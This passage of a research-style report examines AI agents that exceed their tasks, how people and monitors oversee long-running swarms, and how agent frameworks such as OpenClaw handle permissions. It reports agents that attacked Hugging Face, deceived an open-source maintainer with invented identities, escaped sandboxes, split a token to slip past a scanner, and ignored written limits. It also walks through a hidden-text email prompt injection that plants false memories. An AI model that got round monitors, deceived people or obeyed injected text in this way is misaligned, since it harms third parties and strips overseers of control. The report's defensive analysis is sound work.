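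None of the agents alerted a person. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and others raised the matter on the message board instead.

These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis because the investigators had six days at OpenAI to cover over a million board entries and records that often ran to millions of tokens each. Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators also didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail. The basic numbers are more reliable. When they traced 100 random messages, they could identify the sending agent for 99. OpenAI didn't pay them but could remove confidential information. They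 state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

### A rate from 122 runs

Estimating how often agents exceed their task requires data from more than one attack. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a rough rate. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and had open internet access, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

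| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Agents took actions nobody asked for in 8% of runs overall, but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, both closed models. The five other models had no cases in 44 runs combined, but their true average rate could still be almost 7%. The number of affected runs is a better guide than the number of actions, because a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

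That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the files. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

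AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI points out that it had given the agents internet access on purpose, so none had escaped from a sandbox.

These were separate runs by single agents, but they affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The ten runs therefore aren't fully independent, which makes the 8% rate less certain than it would be with 122 independent runs. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and not characters in a simulation.

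### Did Kimi K3 escape from a British government test?

In early August, Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research company, announced that the open-weight Kimi K3 had left its test environment. Frontier ran the test itself using Inspect, software that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away, according to an updated story in Insurance Journal (2026). AISI wasn't involved in the test, though the Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) misleadingly described the incident as an escape from a British government sandbox.

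The undisputed facts are fairly modest. The sandbox allowed some outside connections, including to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. K3 used them to look up answers instead of solving the problems. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* adds that K3 exploited only a mistake in the settings, not an unknown software flaw. K3 also didn't try to break into other companies' websites.

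Frontier and AISI disagree about who was at fault. Frontier called the open connections a leak in the sandbox. AISI replied that its software has no inherent vulnerability, that the problem came from how Frontier had set it up, and that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. Moonshot had not commented when Insurance Journal published its story.

Whether this counts as an escape depends mainly on Frontier's instructions to K3. If they prohibited outside help, K3 broke a rule. If they only described the problems, K3 used help that its testers hadn't thought to rule out. The researchers' term "specification gaming", which means reaching the measured goal by a method the tester didn't intend, fits either case. It also describes what the OpenAI agents did, but they went on to attack another company and K3 didn't.

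One test can't support the stronger conclusion that Frontier draws about K3. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, says that the model lacks internal guardrails, and his colleague Paul Kassianik told Wired, as Forkast reports, that it pursues a goal "by any means necessary". Neither Insurance Journal nor The Straits Times gives the number of attempts, so we don't know whether K3 left its test environment every time or once in fifty. Closed models have also left test environments because of faulty settings, according to reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that Engadget mentions. Frontier itself warned, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, that other models with similar access could find the same shortcut.

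Singer also called K3 "a very good hacking model", which is a claim about ability rather than conduct. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest leading models. But Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had shrunk this year.

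Such assessments measure how well a model can attack a system when asked, not how often it does so unasked. The cheating rates from SWE-Marathon are more useful here, and the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 had a lower rate than the closed GPT-5.5. On this evidence, whether a model has open weights is a poor predictor of whether it will follow the rules.

### "Excessive proactiveness"

Moonshot's warning about K3's "excessive proactiveness" is stronger evidence than Frontier's test in one respect, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. But Moonshot doesn't say how often this happens or give any examples.

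Suppose K3 is repairing a program and needs a package that won't install. A cautious agent would report the problem, while a more proactive one might replace the package, upgrade everything that depends on it and carry on. Many users would be happy with that, so it isn't always a fault, but it is when the decision was the user's to make.

Operators can put the tighter limits that Moonshot recommends in the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, or in AGENTS.md, a project's file of rules for coding agents. For example, they could forbid changes outside one folder and require the agent to stop if an installation fails.

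Written limits can help a great deal. After the attack, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from its ChatGPT product and found that the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the prompt's wording. OpenAI also chose and ran the test itself, and it calls similar results with its coding product preliminary.

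Even so, agents can understand a limit and ignore it. In July, the agents knew the instructions allowed only one route to the flag, and some wrote that they had no permission to touch Hugging Face. Moonshot's advice is worth following, but it can't replace a technical barrier when an action could do serious damage.

### Four explanations

**Faulty tasks.** Unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their number, they came up about 47 times as often as the others. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to search for other routes. Faulty instructions also played a part in AISI's runs, sometimes leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But bad tasks can't be the whole explanation, because AISI's agents also exceeded their task in some runs with correct instructions, and an agent with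 an impossible task could say so and stop.

Training that rewards agents for finishing a task can discourage them from stopping. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time. The website didn't allow this, so the agent took control of the computer and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. We would expect that increase if rewards were the cause, although other things also change as a model trains.

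Persistence seems to make the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. Moonshot likewise attributes K3's proactiveness to its training on long, difficult tasks. The two developers, one with closed models and one with open weights, blame the same kind of training.

**Unclear scope** explains AISI's results better than OpenAI's. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary. This explanation also best fits Moonshot's warning about unclear requests. The Hugging Face attackers, however, often recognised that they were out of scope.

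**Influence between agents.** One attacking agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI now believes that training its models with an official collaboration tool taught them to look for other agents even without it. Some agents in training then found improvised channels, and the rewards reinforced this. The internal model had also trained while the first message board existed, so it may have learned to expect one.

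The 90% participation rate nevertheless exaggerates how persuasive the board was, because most of the agents that found it were already looking for ways to cheat. They were also a small minority of all the agents. If OpenAI started at least 20,000, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another route, and training had rewarded them for finding one. The board then turned many separate attempts into a single large one. AISI's worst case shows that an agent acting alone can deceive people and try to plant malicious code. A swarm adds scale and speed, because hundreds of agents can immediately use what one discovers.

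### What may carry over to open-weight swarms

The findings about single agents are the most likely to apply to open-weight agents, because they depend on rewards for finishing difficult tasks, which developers of open-weight agents also use. K3's proactiveness and its conduct in Frontier's test also suggest that the findings apply, though no rate is available for either.

Agents can also behave this way outside cyber tests. OpenAI's first case, on 8 May, began with a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access, so it tried to break through the package store. Ordinary operators often create similar tasks, such as ones with an expired password or a link to a moved file.

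It is less clear whether a Kimi swarm would organise itself as the OpenAI agents did, because PARL doesn't train sub-agents to contact one another. Sub-agents in a full-sized swarm probably also have short runs, which leave little time to explore, while OpenAI's agents had budgets that could last for days. A long run by a single K3 agent may therefore be riskier per step than a large swarm of short-lived agents.

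However, an operator shouldn't rely on the swarm's structure to keep its agents apart. OpenAI didn't intend to give its agents a message board, but they made one out of a package store. Agents on a shared software project can all write to the same files, and the agents in Anthropic's compiler project deliberately coordinated this way. Agents in an open-weight swarm would have the same opportunity to coordinate, and their operator could run them for longer than Moonshot does.

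K3's weaker cyber skills would probably limit the damage for now. One of the METR investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and feared it might be the last. That is one person's judgement about where AI is heading, and there is too little evidence on open-weight swarms to confirm or refute it. Researchers could test such swarms directly by giving a Kimi swarm a mix of possible and impossible tasks, a shared folder and a clear written limit, then counting how often its agents break the limit with and without access to each other's notes.

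## Can people oversee agents that run day and night?

K2.6 made 4,000 tool calls in its 12-hour Zig run. One person would need 33 hours to read them at 30 seconds each, so three people reading without a break would only just keep up with one agent. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in July. Reading those at 10 seconds each would take one person 194 hours, or almost five working weeks, and 10 seconds is too short to work out what a file does when it runs.

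A full-time supervisor works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that never stops runs without its supervisor about three quarters of the time. K2.6's operations agent ran for five days, and a supervisor working eight hours a day would have missed 80 of those 120 hours.

Reading a sample saves time but can miss the harmful steps. If 5 of the 4,000 steps do damage, someone who spends over three hours reading 400 steps at random has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. So people can't oversee long runs just by reading them.

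### Four kinds of oversight

People can approve each action before it happens, watch the run and interrupt it, review the result, or limit in advance what the agent can reach. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers combine these methods and often begin oversight before the agent runs, while configuring it and planning the work.

| Kind of oversight | What it can catch | At night | At high speed or with many agents |
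|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A dangerous command before it runs | The run waits until somebody wakes up | Requests arrive faster than anyone can judge them |
| Watching and interrupting | An agent heading in the wrong direction | Nobody is watching | Damage may come before a person can react |
| Reviewing the result | Faults in the finished work | Happens the next morning, after any outside damage | Changes pile up, and they don't show everything the agents did |
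| Limiting access in advance | Use of files, accounts or websites outside the limits | Works as well as by day | Works for any number of agents, but all of them can use the same gap |

In the earlier repair example, the operator forbade changes to the failing test. An approval request would show such a change beforehand, someone watching might notice it, and a reviewer could find it among the edited lines. Making the test file read-only would prevent the change even when no one is awake. But the operator can't use file permissions to judge the edits that the agent needs to make.

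### Approving each action

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for its closed Claude models, asked users for approval by default before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent. At one point in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

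Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approval requests with that monitor. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own projects may do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss on these grounds, and it matters more for long runs, because an agent that asks for permission at one step in 20 would make 200 requests in a 4,000-step run.

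*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way. The results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

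Asking people for approval less often may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its single actions. Some of the rejected plans are surely matters of taste, but the rejections suggest that people exercise judgement when they have something substantial to review.

An operator could therefore require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible. At that rate, a 4,000-step run would include 32 such actions, which a person could check in about an hour at two minutes each. The 0.8% figure is rough because a Claude model classified each call without seeing the longer sequence around it.

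### Watching and interrupting

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who have run 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in when needed, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also be taking on harder tasks.

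This is encouraging about people at their desks, but we can infer little from it about overnight runs, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and only one in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 45 minutes. People were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest tool calls, but in only 67% of the most complex ones.

Speed also makes oversight harder. K2.6 made a tool call about every 11 seconds in the Zig run. If 300 sub-agents worked at that pace, they would make about 1,600 tool calls in the minute a person might need to read an alert and press a stop button.

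An agent can also stop to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This helps even at night if the agent waits for an answer. Other agents that run on open-weight models may not do the same. Moonshot warns that K3 may make its own decisions when a request is unclear.

### Reviewing more than people can read

The most detailed evidence on review comes from a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which colleagues normally review before it is added.

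| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, averaged over the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. AI did not cause all of the increase, and He and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that it raised output by a factor of 1.46. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

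People at the company did more reviewing than before, but not enough. The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so roughly nine times as many had no human reviewer. Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, although the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

The company may not have needed so much human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. That is fair evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

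People who run many agents review even less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the code repositories of 224 organisations, reports that the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% for operators of agent fleets. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up.

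Even a reviewer with enough time can miss a fault when nothing draws attention to it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on the others.

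A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one trouble-free task in between. The numbers are small, and participants only had to check one function at a time, which is much easier than reviewing thousands of new lines in the morning alongside a message that all tests pass.

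### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that checks an agent's actions and blocks them or raises an alarm. It can work through the night and keep pace with a swarm. But harmful steps are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of steps raises four false alarms in a 4,000-step run. If the run contains one harmful step and the monitor catches it, four of the five alarms are false. An operator with 50 such runs a night would wake up to 200 false alarms and might soon dismiss them as readily as people click through approval requests.

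Developers can reduce false alarms by setting a monitor to flag fewer actions, but it then misses more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both kinds of error. The monitor it describes first applies a quick filter, then examines the flagged actions more carefully.

| Stage of the monitor | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | False blocks in 4,000 steps |
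|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 340 |
| Filter and careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 16 |

Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real cases, so the true rate for the full monitor could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to clean up a pull request doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Willison agrees that the monitor is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment.

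When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually has to find another way, and no person is alerted. The harness calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and if no one is available, it ends the run. False blocks therefore cause little disruption in short sessions but can end long ones. With an average of 16 false blocks per 4,000 steps, about one in five harmless runs of that length would reach the limit of 20. An operator would have to raise the limit for longer runs or accept that many will stop before morning.

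Swarms need an additional check. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the orchestrator, so a monitor that sees only the sub-agent's session may treat any assignment as the user's request. Auto mode checks each task when the orchestrator delegates it, then checks the sub-agent's whole record when the sub-agent reports back. The first check can block the task, but the second only adds a warning. An operator could add similar checks to an open-weight swarm's harness without changing the agents' model.

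### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of faults. If they all miss the same faults, the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

AI reviewers fall between these extremes. A standard formula converts a group of k reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

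effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. If the three reviewers above had the same correlation, about 7% of faults would get past all three under a common statistical model, nearly nine times the rate for independent reviewers.

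Using different models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. Both papers tested judges of text, so the numbers may differ for monitors of coding agents.

Giving reviewers different information, as Lin describes for Cursor's swarm, may be a better way to make their errors less alike. Ordinary tests and file permissions differ even more from an AI reviewer because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

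### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose a coding agent opens a settings file to find out why a program fails, copies the settings into a bug report, and posts the report on the project's public bug tracker. If the settings included a password, the agent has published it. A monitor that judges each action separately will probably allow all three, because each is routine and the danger comes from the combination of what the agent read and where it posted it.

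In a swarm, one sub-agent might read the settings, another write the report and a third post it. None of their records would contain the whole sequence, and the orchestrator's might not either. Moonshot AI says that Kimi's sub-agents send the orchestrator only their key conclusions. A conclusion such as "bug found and reported" leaves out which files the sub-agent opened, what it tried first, which settings it changed and whether it doubted that it had permission. The operator then reads a summary of these summaries. Moonshot's product does show each sub-agent's progress, the tools it uses and the websites it visits, but someone still has to look at this information and connect the sub-agents' steps.

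OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a closed model that worked for very long periods got past controls designed for single actions. In one test, OpenAI staff with access to the model told it to post its results only on Slack. The test's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

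In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the computers that graded the test. A scanner stopped it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. The scanner missed this because it only looked for complete tokens. The model told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so anyone reading along could have objected.

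OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models tended to forget them over long runs. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This suits overnight runs well because the agent waits for the user instead of acting, and a false alarm loses only some hours of work.

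Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and that everything they missed was low severity. It doesn't give the number of replays, the share caught or the rate of false alarms, so outsiders can't judge how good the monitor is.

"Low severity" also seems too mild a rating for some of the misses. In one, without a good reason, the model connected to its user's other running machines and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because the machine had stopped responding.

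OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access, several weeks before it published its account on 20 July. The attack on Hugging Face, a week before publication, came from a separate test, so it doesn't contradict the claim about staff use, but it shows that a monitor protects only the runs it covers.

### Stopping a run

The simplest way to stop a run is to set a limit before it starts. The harness can end the run after a certain time, number of steps or amount spent, even if everyone is asleep. In a swarm, the limit has to cover all the agents together. If each of 300 sub-agents can spend $5, the swarm can spend $1,500, and more if the orchestrator can keep starting new ones. Moonshot AI's guide to the K2.6 swarm covers how to follow a run but not how to cap its cost or stop it. An operator who builds a harness for the downloaded model can add both.

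Limits on time and money restrict how much an agent can do, but not which actions it can take. An agent can delete a database in its first minute, before it reaches either limit. A sudden stop can also leave work half finished, for example with some of a company's records converted to a new format and the rest in the old one.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the files and data, help the operator recover from a bad run. If the harness saves one every two hours, the operator loses at most two hours of good work, as long as somebody can tell when things went wrong. That requires a record of the agents' actions, yet only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing them. The copies must also be somewhere the agents can't write to, or the same mistake could destroy the originals and the copies.

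Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo anything that has left the system. OpenAI quickly closed the post its model had made on GitHub, but other participants in the test, including an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

For this reason, it helps to make actions reversible. An agent can write emails as drafts, move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and work on a copy of the database. The operator reviews the drafts and deletions in the morning. This takes some time, but it lets the agent continue through the night without a person approving each step. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

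Agents also need credentials, the passwords and keys that give them access to other services. If a swarm has its own credentials, the operator can revoke them without locking out people or other programs. The services then refuse the agents' requests, even if some are still running on a machine nobody has found. Credentials that expire after an hour give the same protection without anyone having to act. But revoking a swarm's credentials doesn't help if an agent has found or created others, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

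Stopping the orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents. Each runs its own loop, often as a separate program and sometimes on another machine, so it may continue its last assignment after the orchestrator has stopped. An agent can also start programs that the harness doesn't track. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model launched a second session of the company's coding agent with the usual approvals switched off. A stop button that stops only the sub-agents on the harness's list could miss such a session.

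The harness can reduce this risk by running the whole swarm inside one container or virtual machine, a closed-off part of a computer that the operator can shut down at once. For agents running elsewhere, it can issue short-lived credentials and renew them only while the orchestrator is running. Before the first overnight run, an operator can test this setup by stopping the orchestrator partway through a harmless job and checking an hour later whether anything is still using the swarm's credentials or spending its money.

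## What changes when the model runs inside another party's framework?

OpenClaw and Hermes are open-source harnesses that keep an agent running around the clock and connect it to a person's messages, accounts and files. They work with models from many developers, and Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K2.6 performs well in both. But Moonshot doesn't control how an operator sets up such an agent, and the setup largely determines what the agent can do and who can influence it.

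### What OpenClaw adds to a model

OpenClaw is built around a gateway, a program on the operator's computer that connects to services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that when a message arrives, the gateway sends the model the chat history, the skills and the permitted tools. The agent can then write code and run programs on the operator's computer.

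The agent can also start work without a message. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a "heartbeat" that wakes an OpenClaw agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed code and the operator sees nothing. Operators can also schedule jobs for particular times, such as a briefing at 7 every morning.

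The agent's memory consists of text files. OpenClaw keeps the agent's personality, its operating instructions and facts about its owner in separate files, and sends them to the model on every turn. It also keeps daily logs and a file of long-term memories. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. Nous Research's Hermes is stricter. According to *Harness Engineering*, it has two memory files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and the model receives the same copy throughout a session.

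Operators can add skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with code. Nine of the eleven harnesses in the study support the same skill format, so a skill written for one can often work in another. Frameworks can also start sub-agents and use the operator's accounts. By default, OpenClaw running on a personal computer can reach every local file, stored password and service.

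The agents that Shapira and colleagues ran in February 2026 were less independent than this suggests. Scheduled jobs often failed to start, and the agents rarely used heartbeats to pursue a goal on their own. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Moonshot's five-day run with K2.6 came two months later, so newer models may behave differently.

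### One email, from inbox to instruction

Suppose an OpenClaw agent answers a shop's email and receives a refund request. Below the request, the sender has written in white text on a white background that the shop's accountant has a new address, and that the agent should send last month's invoices there and remember the address.

1. At the next heartbeat, the gateway sends the model its instructions, the facts about the owner and a checklist that includes answering customers.
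2. The model calls the mail tool, and the harness returns the whole message. The white letters are invisible to a person but ordinary text to the model.
3. The model now has a single long text containing both the owner's instructions and the sender's. It has to work out which sentences are orders and which are just part of a letter.
4. If it gets this wrong, it calls the mail tool again and attaches the invoices. The harness checks whether the agent may send email. It may, because it has to answer customers, so the invoices go out.
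5. The model adds the new address to the file of facts about the owner. From then on, the harness sends the attacker's sentence to the model as part of the owner's own notes.
6. The agent reports that it has answered a refund request.

This attack is called prompt injection. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls it agent hijacking and warns that the instructions can come from emails, websites or code repositories. Every tool in the example worked as intended, so the attack doesn't need a software flaw. The edit in step 5 matters most for an agent that runs for months, because after it, deleting the email no longer removes the instruction.

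A harness can label outside text. Hermes puts the results of untrusted tools between special tags and disables any imitation tags inside them, so that a sender can't fake the end of the untrusted part. But the tags are also text, and the model may ignore them. Limiting the mail tool in step 4 would be more reliable. If the agent could attach invoices only to messages sent to addresses on a fixed list, the model's mistake would do no harm.

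### Who decides what

| Party | What it decides | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model responds to instructions, including those in outside text | Whether the model recognises the hidden lines as an attack |
| Host | Which version of the model runs, and which extra filters check the text | Whether a filter stops the email before the model reads it |
| Framework maker | What the model receives each turn, the default permissions and the logs | Whether the agent can rewrite the file about its owner |
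| Operator | Accounts, tools, skills and who may contact the agent | Whether the agent can send invoices at all |

A framework's design can undermine the model developer's advice. Moonshot AI recommends setting limits in AGENTS.md to curb K3's "excessive proactiveness". This suits a coding tool that only reads the file, but in OpenClaw the agent can also edit it, so a hijacked agent could delete the limits. The operator can prevent this by making the file read-only for the agent, but that removes one of OpenClaw's attractions, the agent's ability to improve its own instructions.

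### How permissions reach sub-agents

If the shop's agent gives the inbox to a sub-agent, the harness determines what the sub-agent can do with it. In Moonshot's own swarm tool, a sub-agent's boundaries are only text that the orchestrator writes, while other harnesses enforce some boundaries in code. The table draws on *Harness Engineering* and on *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent.

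| Harness | Tools a sub-agent gets | How limits carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 16 permitted tools for background workers | Actions that would need a person's approval are refused in the background |
| Codex | The parent's tools, filtered | Same sandbox and command rules as the parent |
| Hermes | Only tools the parent also has, minus six | Three sub-agents at once, which by default can't start more |
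| OpenCode | Depends on permission rules | The parent's prohibitions carry over, but not its permissions |
| Pi (optional extension) | Those listed in the sub-agent's definition | Built-in tools run without approval, with all the user's permissions |
| OpenClaw | Set for each session | Separate process with a new session |
| OpenDev | A list of permitted tools, or a default safe set | Same approval system as the main agent |

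OpenDev shows a sub-agent only the tools on its list. If the shop's sub-agent can read mail but not send it, the lines hidden in the email can't make it forward the invoices. They can still corrupt its report, for instance by making it say that the accountant has a new address. The orchestrator, which can send mail, may then send the invoices there. So the restriction protects the shop only if the orchestrator treats the report as untrusted input, like the email.

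Hermes doesn't let a sub-agent have more tools than its parent, but this rule has a similar limit. It stops an agent from gaining tools by delegating, yet an orchestrator with access to every tool can still pass on nearly all of them.

The framework maker also decides what an investigator can find after a run. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session. OpenDev doesn't save its sub-agents' messages, and Hermes has no append-only log, so an agent could alter the record. A monitor that looks for harmful combinations of steps across a swarm needs the records that these two frameworks lack. An operator who chooses a framework for its features may not notice that they are missing until something has gone wrong.

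### K3 in an unfamiliar harness

Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with its own earlier reasoning, so K3 needs that reasoning in the record. The company's warning about unstable output also covers sessions that K3 takes over from another model. An operator could easily cause such a switch by accident, for example by configuring a framework to use K3 whenever the usual model is unavailable. K3 would then receive a record of actions without any of its own reasoning. Moonshot recommends a harness with verified compatibility, such as its own Kimi Code, but gives no measurements of the instability.

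K3's ability seems to carry over well to other harnesses, provided they are suitable. On DeepSWE, it scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, a harness with a core of only about 100 lines. This is only one benchmark, so the result may not hold for every task.

A model's safety is less likely to carry over to another party's framework, because it depends on which outside text reaches the model, which tools it has and which files it can change. OpenAI's rerun of its July cyber test with ChatGPT's harness and prompt is one example.

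*AutoRedClaw* (2026) shows that older tests can be misleading. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both closed models, fell for at most 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools in four settings, which CAISI lists as an office workspace, travel, Slack and banking. The paper's own test, built for OpenClaw-style agents, has 30 cases for each of five targets: the agent's instructions, memory, personality, facts about its user, and skills. In OpenClaw and in Nanobot, a similar framework, attempts to plant malicious content and attempts to trigger it later each succeeded more than 60% of the time on average.

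The framework alone doesn't explain the gap between 1% and 60%. The researchers drew their cases from attacks that their own automated system had generated, which were probably stronger than those in the older tests. Still, an operator who read only the AgentDojo result would badly underestimate the risk of giving an agent editable memory and downloaded skills. A low score in one harness shows that a model can resist certain attacks under those conditions, but someone has to repeat the test for a different harness.

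### Hijacking tests of open-weight models

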